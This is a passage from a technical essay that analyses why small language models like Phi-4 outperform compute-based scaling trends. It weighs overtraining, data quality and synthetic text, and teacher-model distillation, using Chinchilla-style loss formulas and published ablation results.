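| Original, unrounded | 1.922 | 1.907 | 0.015 |
| Re-estimated | 1.996 | 1.965 | 0.032 |

The re-estimate deserves the most weight because it implies an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches Chinchilla's training and the researchers' two other methods of analysis. The original constants imply about 70. But under all three versions, the smaller model has a slightly higher loss, meaning slightly worse predictions, for the same compute.

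All of this is extrapolation, because the original runs used at most about 500 billion tokens, a twentieth of what Phi-4 trained on. The formula also treats all text as equally useful, although some later versions adjust for quality.

### Size and compute give different answers

Long training can make a small model perform like one three or four times its size, so a forecast based on parameters alone will be too low. With 20 tokens per parameter, a model of Phi-4's size would train on 280 billion tokens, and the re-estimated formula predicts a loss of 2.10. With 10 trillion tokens, the predicted loss falls to 2.00. A model trained at the optimal ratio would need about 50 billion parameters to reach the same loss. By the same calculation, Llama 3 8B should perform like an optimally trained model with about 34 billion parameters.

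This performance requires extra training compute. The 50-billion-parameter model would need only about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, a third of what Phi-4 used. But Phi-4 uses about 71 billion fewer operations for every token it processes, so the savings would offset the extra training compute after about 8 trillion tokens of use. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a popular model.

Overtraining should therefore make a model look slightly worse against a compute trend. If the trend consisted of models trained on 29 tokens per parameter, as Llama 2 70B was, one of them could match Phi-4's predicted loss with 0.33 times Phi-4's compute under the re-estimated constants, or 0.65 times under the unrounded original constants. On the MMLU-Pro slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated, Phi-4 should then fall below the trend by 0.38 or 0.15 in log-odds, respectively. Its leaderboard score is about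 0.9 log-odds above Meta's trend line.

The real penalty is probably smaller, because many of the models that define the trend are also overtrained. Long training should therefore produce a residual of zero or slightly less. The residual could be somewhat further below zero for models with unusually good data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that better data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter, which would put Phi-4 further past its optimum.

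Phi-2 is an even harder case for this explanation. It has fewer parameters than Llama 2 7B and trained on fewer tokens, so the formula must predict a higher loss for it whatever the constants, as long as both models learn from comparable text. These are the scores that Microsoft Research reported, in per cent:

| Model | Compute (FLOPs) | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) |
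|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.23 × 10²³ | 61.1 | 53.7 | 59.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.84 × 10²³ | 16.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 64.1 | 38.3 | 66.5 |

The length of Phi-2's training doesn't explain why it performs so far above the trend. Phi-2 easily beats Llama 2 7B with about a quarter of the training compute. With about 1/37 of the compute used for Llama 2 70B, it comes close to that model in mathematics and passes it in coding. Microsoft built Phi-2 partly from Phi-1.5, whose training the 6ND estimate leaves out, but including it would raise Phi-2's total by only about 5%.

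Something similar is probably true of Gemma 4 E2B. Google DeepMind describes it as roughly matching Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. E2B scores lower on MMLU-Pro (60.0% against 67.6%) but higher on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition (37.5% against 20.8%). E2B would need about 12 times as many training tokens as Gemma 3 27B to equal its training compute. If Gemma 3 27B trained on at least as much text as Gemma 3 12B, E2B would need more than 140 trillion tokens, about four times the Qwen3 figure. A more obvious difference between the models is that Gemma 4 is a reasoning model.

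### Does the formula hold for overtrained models?

The Chinchilla researchers did not test their formula far beyond the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. If models trained that far beyond it do better than the formula predicts, long training could still partly explain why some small models beat predictions based on compute. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*.

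They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The models learned from one of three public collections of web text and other sources, with between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. To make predictions, the researchers rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute C and tokens per parameter, here called R. Assuming that α and β are equal, and with some symbols changed, it becomes

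L = E + (p × R^η + q × R^(−η)) × C^(−η)

where η is half of α, and p and q are constants. The part in brackets depends only on R. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the loss above E therefore falls along a straight line as compute grows, and overtrained models have their own line, parallel to the optimal one and above it. The measured losses showed this pattern. The bracket changes little near its minimum, so a developer can go somewhat past the optimum almost for free. Gadre and colleagues found that models with 10, 40 or 80 tokens per parameter were all roughly as good for their compute as those with 20.

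They then fitted the formula to five small models, only one of them overtrained, and predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. That model had 640 tokens per parameter, close to Phi-4's ratio, and training it took about 300 times as much compute as training the five small models combined. The prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss. A prediction for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter was equally close.

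Benchmark scores were harder to predict. Gadre and colleagues used a second curve, in which the average error rate falls as the loss falls:

Error = ε − k × exp(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ again come from fitting smaller models. The prediction of the average error rate over 17 tasks was off by 0.05% of that rate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and by 3.6% for the overtrained model. At an error rate of 50%, 3.6% would be 1.8 percentage points. Any hidden benefit from overtraining could be no larger than that here, and Phi-4's lead over models with equal compute is many times larger.

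Predictions were much less accurate for single tasks than for the average across tasks. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most sensible ending for a passage, the prediction for the larger model was off by 26% to 82% of the error rate, depending on the training text. The average prediction was also sensitive to which models the researchers used for the fit. When they removed the largest one, the prediction error for the 6.9-billion-parameter model rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. So a miss on one benchmark is weak evidence of anything unusual about a model's training, but a consistent lead across many benchmarks is much harder to explain as noise.

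The experiment has some gaps. All the models in each fit learned from the same text, so the results are weak evidence about developers who use different data. The researchers did no post-training, and their 17 tasks exclude MMLU, on which models this small score close to chance. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B were also trained on well over 640 tokens per parameter.

### Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B

Llama 3 8B looks like the best example of long training, because its MMLU score is close to Llama 2 70B's and the two models had similar compute. A line through the two Llama 2 models, using the log-odds of their scores corrected for guessing, predicts 68.0% for a model with Llama 3 8B's compute. The actual score is only 1.5 points lower, which is what the line predicts for a model with about 0.9 times that compute.

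However, the loss formula predicts that Llama 3 8B will do worse than this. Its predicted compute factor, relative to a model with Llama 2 70B's ratio of tokens to parameters, is 0.42 with the unrounded original constants and 0.18 with the re-estimated ones. Under the re-estimated formula, no amount of extra training could bring an 8-billion-parameter model level with Llama 2 70B, because the smaller model's size would keep its loss at 1.99 or above, and the larger model's predicted loss is 1.965.

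Some other improvement, worth roughly two to five times the compute, probably made up the difference. Ordinary progress could be enough. Mertens and colleagues place the two models in different periods, and they estimate more than fivefold shared progress between those periods for the full sample, though their estimate for major developers alone is much less certain. Better training text is a likely part of that progress and would also help explain Llama 3 8B's lead on HumanEval.

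The near-tie on MMLU may be partly a coincidence, in which the gain from a newer training recipe cancels out the penalty for overtraining. Even so, the prediction from compute was off by far less than it is for the Phi models.

### When small models get more attempts

Overtraining can produce a real advantage at equal training compute if the test lets smaller models make more attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 106 models of up to 901 million parameters. Every model got the same amount of compute per question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was correct. A model with 37 million parameters got about 27 attempts, while one with 455 million got about two.

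On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model solved 49.9% of the questions, compared with 27.3% for the best model near the Chinchilla optimum that used the same training compute. The overtrained models also scored higher on the other seven tasks, although on some of these all the scores were close to zero.

This gives small models a positive residual only under that scoring method. The MMLU-Pro scores used to calculate Phi-4's residual count one answer per question, so extra attempts can't explain it. A forecaster should still check how many attempts a reported score allowed, especially on mathematics and coding tests, where developers sometimes report the best of several.

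### Repeated text

Developers who train for this long can run out of good text and start repeating it. The Chinchilla formula doesn't account for this, since it treats every token as new. Abdin and colleagues trained Phi-4 on its rewritten web pages about 5 times and its code more than twice, and they also repeated its synthetic text. Their figures add up to about 3.3 trillion distinct tokens, a third of the 10 trillion in the compute estimate.

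In the worst case, Phi-4 would have learned nothing from repeated data, and D would be 3.3 trillion. The re-estimated formula would then predict a loss of 2.015 instead of 1.996, and the compute factor relative to Llama 2 70B's ratio would fall from 0.33 to 0.19. Repetition would therefore make Phi-4's high scores harder to explain.

Repeating text probably hurts performance much less than that. Abdin and colleagues compared training runs of equal length. Each run repeated the same synthetic text either 4 or 12 times and used new web pages for the rest. The models trained with 12 repetitions scored higher on MMLU. This suggests that repeating their synthetic text was better than adding more of their web text. It doesn't show that a repeated token is as good as a new one of the same kind, because the runs also differed in how much of each kind of text they used.

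Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that separates the two quantities. With D still standing for all training tokens and U for the distinct ones, it is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and the other new letters are constants to fit. Repetition increases D, which reduces the second part of h but leaves the third part unchanged. The third part represents overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Bryant and Liu compared their formula with earlier ones in 18 tests of extrapolation, some on published data such as Gadre and colleagues' training runs. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of the tests.

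The overfitting term grows with N, so training on the same limited text hurts a large model more than a small one. This could give small models a positive residual if the large models on the trend had repeated a lot of their data. But the model with documented repetition here is Phi-4, and this term can only raise its predicted loss.

### Harder fine-tuning

Long pretraining may also make a model harder to improve afterwards. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The copies came from different points in the model's pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy scored about 2% worse on standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token copy and about the same as the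 1.5-trillion-token copy.

To find out why, the researchers trained much smaller models from scratch and then changed their parameters by adding random noise or fine-tuning. The same change did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Beyond some point, the extra damage outweighed the gains from more pretraining.

It is unclear how far this applies to the models in the table. OLMo-1B began to get worse after about 2,500 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Phi-4 and Llama 3 8B fall between those ratios, and Qwen3 8B is well above both. But no one has shown that the ratio determines when the decline starts.

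The number of tokens may not be the main cause either. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the rate constant for most of the run, the damage from later fine-tuning increased suddenly in copies saved after the rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and most of their models have between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Springer and colleagues' small models all ended with a learning rate of zero and still became more fragile with more tokens, so the learning rate and the number of tokens probably both matter.

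Developers can limit how much general ability a model loses during fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues found that models lost less when fine-tuned at a lower learning rate. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that models lost 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics when they had been trained with a method that makes them less sensitive to small changes in their parameters. In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, overtrained models that were allowed more attempts kept their advantage after fine-tuning, although the best ratio of tokens to parameters was slightly lower than before.

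A developer that handled this problem well could score above competitors that did not, and therefore above a trend line fitted to data that included them. But the effect is small. Near the middle of the scale, a difference of 2 or 3 points on a benchmark corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 or 1.4 in compute, while Phi-4's lead over Meta's trend line corresponds to a factor of about 14.

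## The case that better data explains it

Long training does not explain most of Phi-4's lead. Microsoft's researchers credit their models' training data. The 6ND estimate counts every token equally, so if a model learns as much from one token of well-chosen text as from several tokens of ordinary web text, a model trained on the better text will score above the compute trend.

### The textbook argument

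The argument dates from phi-1, a model that writes short Python functions. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked through samples of the public code that other developers were using to train models and thought that much of it was poor teaching material. Many files make no sense without other files that the model can't see. Others only define constants or lay out buttons on a screen. Useful algorithms are often buried in long functions with little documentation, and some topics come up far more often than others. A person would find it frustrating to learn programming from this code, and the researchers conjectured that the same problems make it harder to train a language model. They wanted training text that was clear, self-contained, instructive and balanced, like a good textbook.

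Gunasekar and colleagues also wanted varied textbooks and exercises, which are hard to get from a language model. A model that writes thousands of exercises from similar prompts tends to repeat the same few with small changes. The researchers therefore varied the textbooks' topics and intended audiences, and restricted the function names that the exercises could use.

For Phi-4, Abdin and colleagues proposed two reasons synthetic text might teach more per token. One is the order in which reasoning appears. A model has to predict text from start to finish, but people don't write in that order. For example, a published solution to a mathematics problem may open with the final answer because the author worked it out and then moved it to the top. A model in training has to predict that answer before seeing any of the working, which is nearly impossible. When a language model writes the solution,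 it predicts each token from the earlier ones, so another model can learn the steps in sequence.

The other way better data can help is by resembling the text that the model will later produce. If a fact appears only in web forums, the model may learn it as something that people write in forums and assign it a low probability in an answer to a user. Rewriting the fact in the style of an answer makes it easier for the model to retrieve. This could raise a benchmark score even if the model has learned no new facts, so this mechanism overlaps with the explanation that small models practise the test format.

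### Phi-1: filtering, textbooks and exercises

Microsoft's main evidence comes from ablations, experiments in which researchers change one ingredient of the training and compare the results. For phi-1, Gunasekar and colleagues started with more than 35 billion tokens of public Python code. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to grade about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a student learning basic coding. They trained a simple classifier to imitate those grades and used it to select about 6 billion tokens. They also used GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, to generate just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks.

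The HumanEval scores below are for models with 350 million parameters. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each percentage corresponds to a whole number of solved problems.

| Training text | HumanEval | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.19% | 20 |
| Filtered code | 17.68% | 29 |
| Filtered code and synthetic textbooks | 20.12% | 33 |

The first two rows compare models of the same size, and the unfiltered run had more training. It took 96,000 steps, or about 200 billion tokens, and its score had stopped improving. The filtered run took 36,000 steps, or about 75 billion tokens. The better text therefore produced a higher score with less than half the compute, and more training on the worse text would not have made up the difference. The gain from adding textbooks is much less certain, because it amounts to four problems on a small test.

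The larger phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters. After training on about 51 billion tokens of filtered code and textbooks, including repeats, its base model scored 29%. A 2.7-billion-parameter model from the company Replit used about 20 times as much training compute and scored 21.9%, although phi-1 had the advantage of specialising in Python.

Gunasekar and colleagues then fine-tuned the base model on 180 million tokens of synthetic exercises, which raised its score from 29% to 50.6% and added only about 6% to the training compute. In each exercise, the model completes a Python function from a description, as in HumanEval, so much of the jump may come from practice on the test format. The researchers checked the exercises for overlap with HumanEval. They also give a few examples in which the fine-tuned model handled graphics libraries better, even though the exercises didn't use them. But the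 filtering result is better evidence for the data explanation, because it doesn't depend on text in the format of the test.

### Phi-1.5: web text against synthetic text

Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, extended the approach to common sense and general knowledge. They chose 20,000 topics and had a language model write about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like material on them. They then trained three versions of phi-1.5, all with the architecture of phi-1. One learned only from filtered web text and code. Another learned from the synthetic text and phi-1's training data, and the last from a mixture of everything. These are their scores, in per cent:

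| Benchmark | Web only | Synthetic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| MMLU | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | 32.9 | 44.4 | 44.9 |
| HumanEval | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 |
| GSM8K | below 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 |

The MMLU figure for the synthetic version is lower than the 44% that Ruan and colleagues recorded for the same model, probably because the evaluation setups differed.

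Synthetic text barely changed scores on HellaSwag but raised them greatly on GSM8K. If it simply made every token more useful, the gains should have been more even. Part of the GSM8K gain came from the models trained on synthetic or mixed data writing code to solve the problems. The synthetic textbooks also contained exercises with answers, which the researchers think taught the model to respond to questions without instruction tuning.

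The mixed version scores highest in every row, but it trained on 300 billion tokens and the synthetic version on only 150 billion. Its lead could come from the web text or from twice the compute.

Filtering alone had a smaller effect. The web-only version took most of its text from the collection used to train Falcon-RW, another model with 1.3 billion parameters, but used only about 15% of that collection. It scored 30.9% on MMLU, while Falcon-RW scored 25.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

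### Phi-4: how much of the text should be synthetic?

Microsoft used a more elaborate method for Phi-4. Abdin and colleagues created 50 types of synthetic dataset, most of them starting from passages or questions that people had written. They had a language model answer each question several times. If all the answers agreed, they discarded the question as too easy, and if none agreed, they discarded it as too hard or ambiguous. Models also turned passages into exercises and discussions, and criticised and revised their own drafts. The researchers ran tests on the code that models produced.

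Human-written text still mattered. Abdin and colleagues found that questions written by people worked substantially better than synthetic ones, and that small errors in a source passage could badly damage the text a model generated from it. By token count, the final training mixture was 40% synthetic data, 15% web pages rewritten by a model, 20% code, 15% filtered web pages, and 10% books, papers and similar sources.

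The earlier finding that repeating synthetic text raised MMLU scores more than adding new web pages is also relevant to data quality. But both runs in each comparison continued from the same model, which had already trained on a lot of web text, so the result is about which data to add at that point.

Abdin and colleagues next trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone, with more than 20 passes over each source. Compared with the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3, it scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval, 4.9 higher on MATH and 4.0 higher on MMLU-Pro, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. When rewritten web pages made up half the text, the TriviaQA gap shrank to 7.7 points. Phi-3 had also learned from a lot of synthetic text, and the new model used newer sources, so this compares two Phi training recipes, not synthetic text with web text.

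The most tightly controlled test used models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. Abdin and colleagues kept a quarter of the training mixture fixed and varied the shares of synthetic text, filtered web pages and rewritten pages in the rest. The table shows how many points each version scored above or below the final Phi-4 mixture.

| Division of the other 75% | MMLU-Pro | MATH | HumanEval | TriviaQA | Average of 8 tests |
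|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | −3.6 | −5.4 | −1.2 | +3.3 | −2.2 |
| Mostly synthetic | +3.7 | +4.0 | −6.1 | −3.0 | +0.8 |
| Synthetic and rewritten pages | +1.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 | −3.7 | +0.4 |
| Synthetic and web pages | +0.9 | −0.7 | −4.3 | +6.9 | 0.0 |

On MMLU-Pro, the mostly synthetic version scored 7.3 points higher than the version with equal shares. Based on the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated, this difference corresponds to 2.6 to 4.5 times as much compute if the scores, corrected for guessing, were between 20% and 50%. A version with no synthetic text might have fallen further behind. But Abdin and colleagues also say that post-training largely closed the gap between the final mixture and the versions with more synthetic text. Developers may therefore be able to get some of the benefit of a better pretraining mixture in post-training instead.

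The loss on TriviaQA makes the data explanation more believable. Text that concentrates on reasoning should help a model reason but leave it with fewer obscure facts, and the finished Phi-4 fits this pattern. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it scored 3.0%, while Phi-3 scored 7.6% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 20.9%. Forecasts for Phi models should probably be higher for reasoning tests and lower for recall tests than training compute alone would suggest.

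### DataComp-LM

All of these ablations come from the company whose models need explaining. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a public test of the same idea in *DataComp-LM*. They collected 240 trillion tokens of web text and fixed the model design, training code and number of training tokens at each of five scales, so participants may change only the text. The scales range from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and training compute varies about 600-fold. Each trained model is scored on 53 tests.

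The researchers ran 416 experiments and found that the choice of filter made a large difference. The best filter was a simple text classifier. Their examples of good text for training it were instructions paired with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. They kept the 10% of documents that the classifier rated highest.

The cleanest measure of the reduction in compute is a comparison with FineWeb-Edu, another public collection already filtered for quality. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of the new text scored 38.3% on MMLU, while one trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. The first model also had a higher average score on 22 other tasks. The better text therefore cut the compute needed to reach the same MMLU score by slightly more than half.

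Li, Fang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, adding some code and mathematics. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, compared with 66.2% for Llama 3 8B, and its average across all 53 tests was less than a point lower. Training Llama 3 8B took 6.6 times as much compute.

This comparison controls for much less, and overtraining inflates its figure of 6.6. Llama 3 8B trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, a level at which extra text helps little, while the new model trained on fewer than 400. Under the re-estimated Chinchilla formula, the two models' useful compute would differ by a factor of 2.6 if they had learned from the same text. The original formula with unrounded constants gives 3.7. So better text, or some other improvement in the recipe, has to account for a factor of only about 2.6 to 3.7.

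DataComp-LM reports that its models are less competitive in code and mathematics, where Phi's lead is largest. The paper is good evidence that better text can save compute, but weaker evidence that filtered web pages could produce a model like Phi.

### BeyondWeb and the reasons rewriting works

One of the largest outside tests of synthetic text is DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), which presents BeyondWeb, a method for rewriting web pages. DatologyAI has a stake in the result because it sells data curation and BeyondWeb is part of its product. In the company's experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb needed 23.2 billion tokens to match a model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. That is 7.7 times fewer tokens. Compared with Nemotron-Synth, a strong synthetic dataset from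 Nvidia, BeyondWeb needed 2.7 times fewer.

These figures leave out the compute used to rewrite the pages. BeyondWeb also started from a carefully selected set of pages, so part of its advantage over RedPajama comes from filtering. The smaller saving is probably a better guide to what rewriting adds for a developer that already selects its data carefully.

DatologyAI also studied why synthetic text helps, by training models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Most runs used an even mix of web and synthetic tokens. The scores are averages over 14 tests.

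| Text added to 10 billion tokens of good web text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| Plain summaries of the web text | 46.7% |
| Cosmopedia, a public collection of synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories | 47.1% |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries from a one-line instruction, yet training on them worked almost as well as training on Cosmopedia, which took a larger model and a planned list of topics. Much of the benefit of textbook-style data may therefore come from packing more information into each token, and little from the teaching style. BeyondWeb's further gain shows that condensing isn't the only thing that helps, though DatologyAI has an obvious reason to stress that good results take expertise.

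The company also tested whether training text should resemble the conversations in which people use models. It estimated that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational. Raising the conversational share of the training text improved scores modestly, and the benefit soon levelled off. This gives some support to the idea that training text should resemble later use, but not to the idea that the effect is large. However, the experiment used existing conversational pages, so it did not directly test Abdin and colleagues' claim, which is about rewriting facts into the style of an answer.

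### Do the savings last at larger scale?

A saving measured on a small model is useful to a forecaster only if it also holds for a large one. DatologyAI reports gains over RedPajama of 6.7 points at 1 billion parameters, 7.3 at 3 billion and 7.1 at 8 billion. But the smallest model trained on a trillion tokens and the others on 180 billion, so the three models' training compute differs by less than a factor of three. The results show that the gain doesn't depend much on model size. They provide little evidence about whether it holds with much more compute, and Phi-4 used about 100 times as much as the largest of the three.

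In DataComp-LM, Li, Fang and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing text across a wider range of scales and measured how closely the results agreed with those for a 7-billion-parameter model. The correlation was 0.98 for models with 3 billion parameters and 0.84 for models with 400 million, which used nearly 300 times less compute than the largest model. Text that helped a small model usually helped a larger one too, but the agreement was weaker when the difference in scale was greater.

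Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They prepared 23 versions of a web collection, including some rewritten by a language model in a textbook style inspired by Phi. They trained more than 2,000 models on these versions, using up to 8 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and fitted a Chinchilla-style formula to the results for each version. The curves often crossed, so the version that gave the lowest loss at a small scale was not always the best at a large one. Combining synthetic and natural text worked better than using either alone, but the best ratio changed with compute.

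Ardalani and colleagues measure loss on many kinds of text, such as emails, legal documents and film subtitles, while DataComp-LM measures test scores. A dataset could easily be good for one measure and poor for the other. Several of the crossings also depend on extending the fitted curves far beyond the models anyone trained.

Ardalani and colleagues estimate that removing exact duplicates, which made up 17% of the text, improved compute efficiency 100-fold, one of the largest savings in the study. But their fitted values for E, the loss that no amount of training can remove, range from 0.05 to 1.35 across the filtered versions of the text. The true value probably doesn't vary that much, and a small error in E can greatly change the projected saving. The finding that rankings can change is therefore more believable than the 100-fold figure.

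Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, provide a way to describe whether an advantage lasts. If error falls as a power of compute in two conditions, the ratio of the errors is also a power of compute:

G = g × C^d

Here G is the error in one condition divided by the error in the other, g sets the size of the gap, and d shows how the gap changes with compute. If d is zero, the relative gap stays the same as compute increases. If models trained on the worse dataset improve faster than those trained on the better one, the gap will shrink.

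Held and colleagues trained 85 models on each of three text collections, using matched amounts of compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. The collections were the filtered text from DataComp-LM, the openly licensed text in CommonPile, and Nemotron-CC, which combines web pages with synthetic rewrites. They used the formula to compare subjects in MMLU. At the smallest scale, models trained on CommonPile had 29% higher loss on the humanities than on science and mathematics, but the gap fell below 5% by 10²⁰ FLOPs. Over the same range, the gap fell from 21% to 4% for Nemotron-CC and from 21% to 12% for the DataComp-LM text.

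So some of the weaknesses that come from a particular choice of text fade as models grow. That doesn't show that one collection's overall lead over another fades, because the comparison is between subjects within each collection. The largest of these models also used only about 1/8,400 of Phi-4's compute. Still, the fading is a reason not to assume that a large difference between two small models will carry over in full to larger ones.

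### How much of Phi-4's lead could data explain?

When the comparison text was already good, the savings fall in a fairly narrow range. They are slightly over 2-fold against FineWeb-Edu, 2.7-fold against Nemotron-Synth, and about 2.6- to 3.7-fold against Llama 3 8B after allowing for overtraining. Abdin and colleagues' change of data mixture was equivalent to a similar saving. Phi-4's lead over Meta's trend line on the public leaderboard is much larger, at about 14-fold.

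Meta also filters its data, so the larger savings over RedPajama are the wrong comparison. A threefold saving would explain about two-fifths of Phi-4's lead in log-odds and leave a factor of nearly 5 for other causes. Microsoft's text may be better than the public collections, in which case data would explain more, but researchers outside the company can't test this directly without the text. If the advantage comes mainly from synthetic text, the effect of better data is hard to separate from the effect of the stronger model that generated it.

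### Adding quality to the loss formula

Forecasters would like to put data quality into the formula instead of treating it as an unexplained residual. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a parameter Q to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

Q is 1 for clean text and approaches 0 as the text gets worse. The exponent γ measures how sensitive the loss is to quality. When Q is 1, the formula is the same as before, and lower values of Q increase the part of the loss that comes from limited data.

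To estimate γ, Subramanyam and colleagues damaged ordinary web text by replacing half the tokens in some passages with random ones. The fraction of passages they damaged ranged from none to half. If they damaged 25% of the passages, they set Q to 0.75. They trained small models on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens at seven levels of quality, with three runs for each combination. The fit gave β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401.

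They take the low value of γ as a sign that models tolerate damaged text well, with the effective amount of data falling more slowly than quality. This seems to be a mistake for their language models. The data term can also take the form

B/(D × Q^(γ/β))^β

and γ/β is about 1.01. The effective number of tokens is therefore almost exactly D × Q. A collection in which half the passages are damaged is worth about half as many tokens, as if the damaged passages taught the model nothing. Their conclusion does hold for a second set of models trained to translate, where the ratio is about 0.7.

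The formula accounts sensibly for noise but fits textbook data poorly. The researchers give unmodified web text a Q of 1, the maximum, so text that teaches more than a web page would need a Q above 1. They also suggest a broader definition of Q based on the text's total defects, which include repetition and synthetic material. By that definition, Phi-4 had poor data, because it was trained on its synthetic text many times.

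Allowing Q to rise above 1 would not fix the formula. Suppose Phi-4's text was so good that the data term disappeared. Under the re-estimated Chinchilla constants, its loss would then be about 1.96. A model with Llama 2 70B's ratio of tokens to parameters would reach that loss with only 1.2 times Phi-4's compute. The unrounded original constants give a factor of about 11. Both factors are below 14 because Phi-4 trained on so many tokens that most of its reducible loss comes from its size rather than its supply of text.

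If better data is the main explanation, it must do more than substitute for extra tokens. Ardalani and colleagues found that changes to the text affected every constant in the formula, including those that govern the benefit of more parameters. Textbook data might help a small model use its limited capacity better, for example by storing methods instead of obscure facts. It might also raise test scores without lowering the loss on ordinary web text. The weak results on TriviaQA are consistent with both ideas, but the Phi ablations include only test scores, not the losses that could distinguish between them.

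### Is the explanation circular?

A more basic objection is that this explanation is circular if "better data" means whatever text raises benchmark scores. Saying that Phi scores well because of better data would then mean only that it scores well because it was trained on text that raises scores.

The objection has some force, because researchers often do choose data this way. In DataComp-LM, Li, Fang and colleagues chose their filter by comparing the scores of models trained on the output of different filters. Ideas of quality that did not depend on those scores did badly. Human judgements were little help in finding useful text, and keeping the pages with the highest PageRank, which measures how prominently other pages link to them, gave worse results than no quality filter. A classifier trained to prefer text like Wikipedia did worse than the one trained on instructions and simple explanations.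 Abdin and colleagues also used benchmark results to choose Phi-4's data mixture.

Still, choosing a filter by its scores can produce a testable prediction. Li, Fang and colleagues chose their filter using short training runs, and the text it selected then produced a strong model in a run about ten times as long. If the filter had won by chance, its advantage should have shrunk in the longer run. They lacked the compute to study random variation between runs properly, but chance is unlikely to explain a model that nearly matches Llama 3 8B across 53 tests. The filter might have favoured pages that resemble the tests, which would be a real but less impressive cause of the high scores.

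The best reply is to define quality before looking at any scores. Gunasekar and colleagues came close to this with phi-1. GPT-4 graded code on its educational value, without reference to HumanEval, and the filtering still raised the HumanEval score. DatologyAI's instruction to summarise text also mentioned no test, and the summaries still raised the average score. These experiments show that text with a property that can be described in advance can raise scores. But the gains were 5.5 points on HumanEval and 1.2 points on an average of 14 tests, much smaller than the lead attributed to the full Phi recipe.

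## The case that a larger teacher model explains it

Other language models wrote or rewrote more than half of Phi-4's training text. Training those models took a lot of compute, and Phi-4's 6ND total includes none of it. If some of a larger model's ability (the teacher's) passes to a smaller model (the student), the student will score above the trend for its own compute. Its high score may therefore come from the teacher's uncounted compute rather than from a more efficient way to train.

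Abdin and colleagues at Microsoft acknowledge that earlier Phi models largely distilled the abilities of GPT-4, but they argue that Phi-4 goes further.

Developers use larger models to improve smaller ones in several ways. Microsoft uses larger teacher models to generate training text for the Phi models. Google trains small Gemma models to match a teacher's output probabilities. Nvidia made its Minitron models by pruning, which means cutting parts out of a larger model and retraining the rest. Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and says it also used a teacher's output probabilities to train them.

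### Text written by a teacher

A student model trained on a teacher's text learns in the ordinary way, by predicting the next token. This requires only the teacher's text, so developers can use any model whose answers they can get. The teacher's ability reaches the student through the choice of facts, the worked steps and the corrections in the text. Developers also use teacher models to help choose text that people wrote. To filter web pages for Phi-4, Abdin and colleagues trained small classifiers on about a million judgements by language models.

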